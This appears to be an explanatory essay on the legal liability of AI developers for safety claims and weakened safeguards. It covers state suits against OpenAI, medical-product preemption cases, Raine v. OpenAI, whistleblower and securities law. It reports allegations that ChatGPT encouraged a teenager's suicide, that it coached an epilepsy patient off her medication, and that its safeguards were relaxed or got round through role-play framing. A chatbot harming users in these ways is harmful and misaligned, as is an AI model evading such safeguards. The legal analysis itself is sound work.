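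Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on October 14. The October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states cite guardrails that are easy to get around, the age rating OpenAI claimed for its app, and an unfulfilled pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research. The eight states used much of the same wording but filed separately, so nine state courts, including Florida's, may end up judging similar claims. These cases are in addition to California's November suit over the Hugging Face attack. None of the cases appears to have reached a judgment by early December.

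### Approval as a shield and a tie

People injured by a product can sue its maker under state law, but they usually have to prove that its design or warnings were defective and that the defect caused the injury. A regulator's approval can change these rules completely.

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on its label. Riegel and his wife sued the maker, Medtronic. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that this barred their claims. Congress had forbidden states to impose medical device safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones, and a jury that found the approved design too dangerous would in effect impose such a requirement.

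The court said a state may still award damages when a maker has departed from the federal requirements, because the state is then only enforcing the same duty. Approval therefore protects a company as long as it sells what the regulator approved, and a company that changes the product without telling the regulator can lose that protection for the part it changed.

Suppose Congress passed a similar law for AI, and a regulator approved a model with a classifier that blocks every request scoring 0.3 or above. A company hacked with the model's help could not sue on the ground that the threshold should have been 0.2, but it could sue if the developer had raised the threshold to 0.5 without permission. It would still have to prove that the change caused the damage. It could do so if the attacker's request scored 0.4, because the approved classifier would have blocked that request. The claim would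 fail if the request scored 0.25, because it would have got through at either threshold.

This gives developers a reason to seek approval and to stick to what was approved, without an inspector having to notice a change first. But if the regulator approved a bad threshold, victims could not sue over it.

Drug makers have less protection than device makers. Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug by a risky method. The FDA-approved label warned of the danger but didn't rule out the method. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the jury's award of damages to Levine. The FDA's approval of the label didn't protect Wyeth, because Congress had passed no clause for drugs like the one for devices, and FDA rules allowed the company to strengthen the warning before the agency approved the change.

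If developers may tighten safeguards immediately, as proposed, an injured person could cite *Wyeth* to argue that they should have tightened a classifier. Device makers may also make some safety improvements immediately, but a clause in their statute has mostly protected them from that argument. Congress would have to decide which rule applies to AI developers. The *Wyeth* rule for drugs seems better suited to a product under constant attack, because it keeps developers under pressure to improve safeguards after approval.

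For now this is hypothetical, because no AI model, including Fable 5, has an approval of the kind that protected Medtronic, and Congress has not barred states from adding requirements of their own. AI developers currently have neither that protection nor a matching obligation to keep to what a regulator approved. Testing by CAISI would probably not be enough to earn the protection. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to protect a pacemaker part that the FDA had let onto the market without a full safety review because it resembled an older product.

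### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known AI case about a changed safeguard is going ahead under ordinary product law. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. In October they amended the suit to accuse OpenAI of deliberately relaxing its safeguards. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME that the amendment changed the claim from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages.

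In the *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines base much of this accusation on documents OpenAI published. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. The first Model Spec, published on May 8, 2024, instead required it to give users "a space" to feel heard, to offer crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". On February 12, 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it instead in a section on taking extra care in risky situations. The Raines say Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day to more than 300.

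Some of this history favors OpenAI. The 2022 guidelines defined self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which doesn't necessarily include a teenager saying he feels hopeless. Flatly refusing to respond to him may also do harm. The 2025 version still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. The Model Spec describes only intended behavior, so the Raines will need internal records to show when the model Adam was using changed and whether the change affected what it told him.

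The family's use of OpenAI's GPT-5 System Card may prove more damaging. They point out that GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm test in the card when testers sent single requests, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns, which is how Adam used it. Both figures can be correct, but a developer that published only the first would badly mislead readers about the product. OpenAI also acknowledged on the day the family sued that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

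OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam had broken its terms of service and had got around its safeguards by saying he was creating a character. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. This account of OpenAI's answer comes from Orlins's *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, an opinion piece that sides with the family.

A weakened safeguard helps a plaintiff show that a safer design was possible, which the two sides dispute in many product cases. A company can hardly argue that nobody could build a safeguard it was already running. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) add in *Catastrophic Liability* that American courts judge carelessness by what is reasonable, not merely by what is customary. They cite a 1932 ruling against the owner of a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but a receiver cost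 little compared with the lost cargo. By that reasoning, safety standards can count in court even when no law requires them.

The law treats repairs more leniently. In negligence cases, plaintiffs generally can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the company was careless before it. California doesn't extend this protection to strict product liability, but the principle is sound, because a developer shouldn't have to fear that fixing a classifier will be treated as an admission of fault.

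In October 2026 another family relied on how the Model Spec ranks its rules. Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died after ChatGPT allegedly coached her to come off her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her parents contrast OpenAI's firm rule against reproducing copyrighted text with its weaker guidance on medical advice. They argue that the company knew how to build a hard limit but didn't build one where their daughter needed it. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since withdrawn the model.

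Raine is now one of the cases coordinated before the San Francisco Superior Court. There were initially 12, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), and at least 18 by June, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). No jury appears to have decided any of them.

Product law also may not apply at all. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a software-based service, and The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that if a court agreed, it could end the product claims. In a similar case against Character Technologies, a federal judge let such claims proceed in 2025. The National Law Review takes this to mean that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that the question stayed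 open. Both readings are possible because the judge was only deciding whether the case could continue, and the parties settled before anyone had to prove anything.

### Why victims can't sue for the lie to the agency

In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court largely prevented injured people from suing on the grounds that a product would never have reached the market if the company had told the regulator the truth. Patients injured by bone screws in their spines had sued a consultant who helped get the screws cleared by the FDA. They said the consultant had told the agency that the screws were for arms and legs, when the maker meant them for spines. The Court ruled that punishing fraud on the FDA is the FDA's job. It worried that companies would overload the agency with unnecessary paperwork to protect themselves from such suits.

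Together with *Riegel*, this means that users of approved devices can sue only if the company departed from a federal requirement and their claim rests on a duty it owed them under state law, such as the duty to make a product carefully. They can't sue just because the company deceived the agency.

In the invented case, a hospital that suffered a break-in could not safely base its claim on what the developer told CAISI. It could argue that *Buckman* doesn't apply because the FDA can investigate and punish fraud in its own approval process, while CAISI mostly tests models by agreement, but no court has settled that question for AI. The hospital would do better to sue over the missing classifier and use the statement to CAISI as evidence that the developer knew the classifier was important, though courts disagree about how far plaintiffs may rely on such evidence.

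### Government customers

A developer that sells to the government faces a harsher law, the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly overcharges the government can owe three times the loss plus a penalty for each false bill. An employee who knows about the overcharging can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, usually 15 to 30%. That share gives an engineer who saw a safeguard removed a much stronger incentive to report it than any whistleblower protection in SB 53.

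The leading case is *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A teenager died after treatment at a Massachusetts clinic where many of the staff lacked the required licenses or supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance program, for their services. The Supreme Court held that a bill can be fraudulent if it describes a specific service but omits that the company broke a requirement that mattered to the government's decision to pay. The test for whether a requirement mattered is strict. If officials knew about the violation and kept paying, that is strong evidence that the requirement didn't matter.

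Suppose a federal agency in the invented case pays $2 million a month under a contract that requires the classifier, and the developer keeps billing for six months after removing it. If the service was worth only $1.5 million a month without the classifier, the loss is $3 million and the developer could owe $9 million plus penalties. The developer would probably owe nothing if it had told the agency in September and the agency had kept paying. It therefore has a reason to report the change, which is also what a regulator would want. The safeguard has to appear in the contract or in some other requirement the agency cares about, so a sentence in a system card isn't enough.

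### Investors

Once a company sells shares to the public, its statements about safety also reach investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can sue over false or misleading statements, and so can shareholders who lost money. Shareholders generally have to prove that a statement was false or misleading in a way that mattered to investors, that the company knew this or was reckless, and that they lost money when the truth came out. A company also files a registration statement before it first sells shares to the public. If that document is false, investors who bought shares under it usually don't have to prove that the company knew.

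Boeing also paid $200 million in 2022 to settle with the SEC over what it had told the public about the 737 MAX. In November 2018, after the first crash, it said the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown, but didn't mention that its safety review had found a problem with MCAS and that a redesign had begun. Investors have accused Boeing of concealing safety problems, but Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case* reports that an appeals court ruled in July 2026 that they had not met the standard for suing as a class.

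A company is usually safe if it only stays silent. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the main securities antifraud rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. If the developer in the invented case were a public company, it could say nothing to investors about the classifier in September, but it would risk liability if its next annual report described the classifier as protecting all users. In practice, companies are punished for repeating old safety claims without checking them, which is easy to do when copying last year's text.

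### Promises too vague or too old

In most of these routes a company can argue that its statements were what courts call *puffery*, talk that nobody should have taken literally. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court threw out a claim by shareholders who had relied on an insurer's statements about its commitment to integrity and to following the rules. Cigna had broken Medicare rules, but the judges thought the statements too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on. The states suing OpenAI will face the same argument wherever they rely on general assurances that ChatGPT is safe.

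A plaintiff can also run out of time. Elon Musk sued OpenAI for turning towards profit, which he considered a betrayal of its founding purpose. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late (Infobae, *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk*, 2026), and Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI's change of direction was public for years, but a company can change a classifier without anyone outside noticing. Some deadlines start only when the victim could have discovered the problem, but others can expire before then.

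Courts are much more willing to hold a company to a precise statement. The 98% figure in the invented card is either right or wrong, and so is the claim that the classifier screens every request. Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.2's safeguards were just as robust as before is vaguer, but it compares two versions that Anthropic has tested. Nothing public suggests the comparison is wrong, and a court could check it by ordering Anthropic to produce both sets of results.
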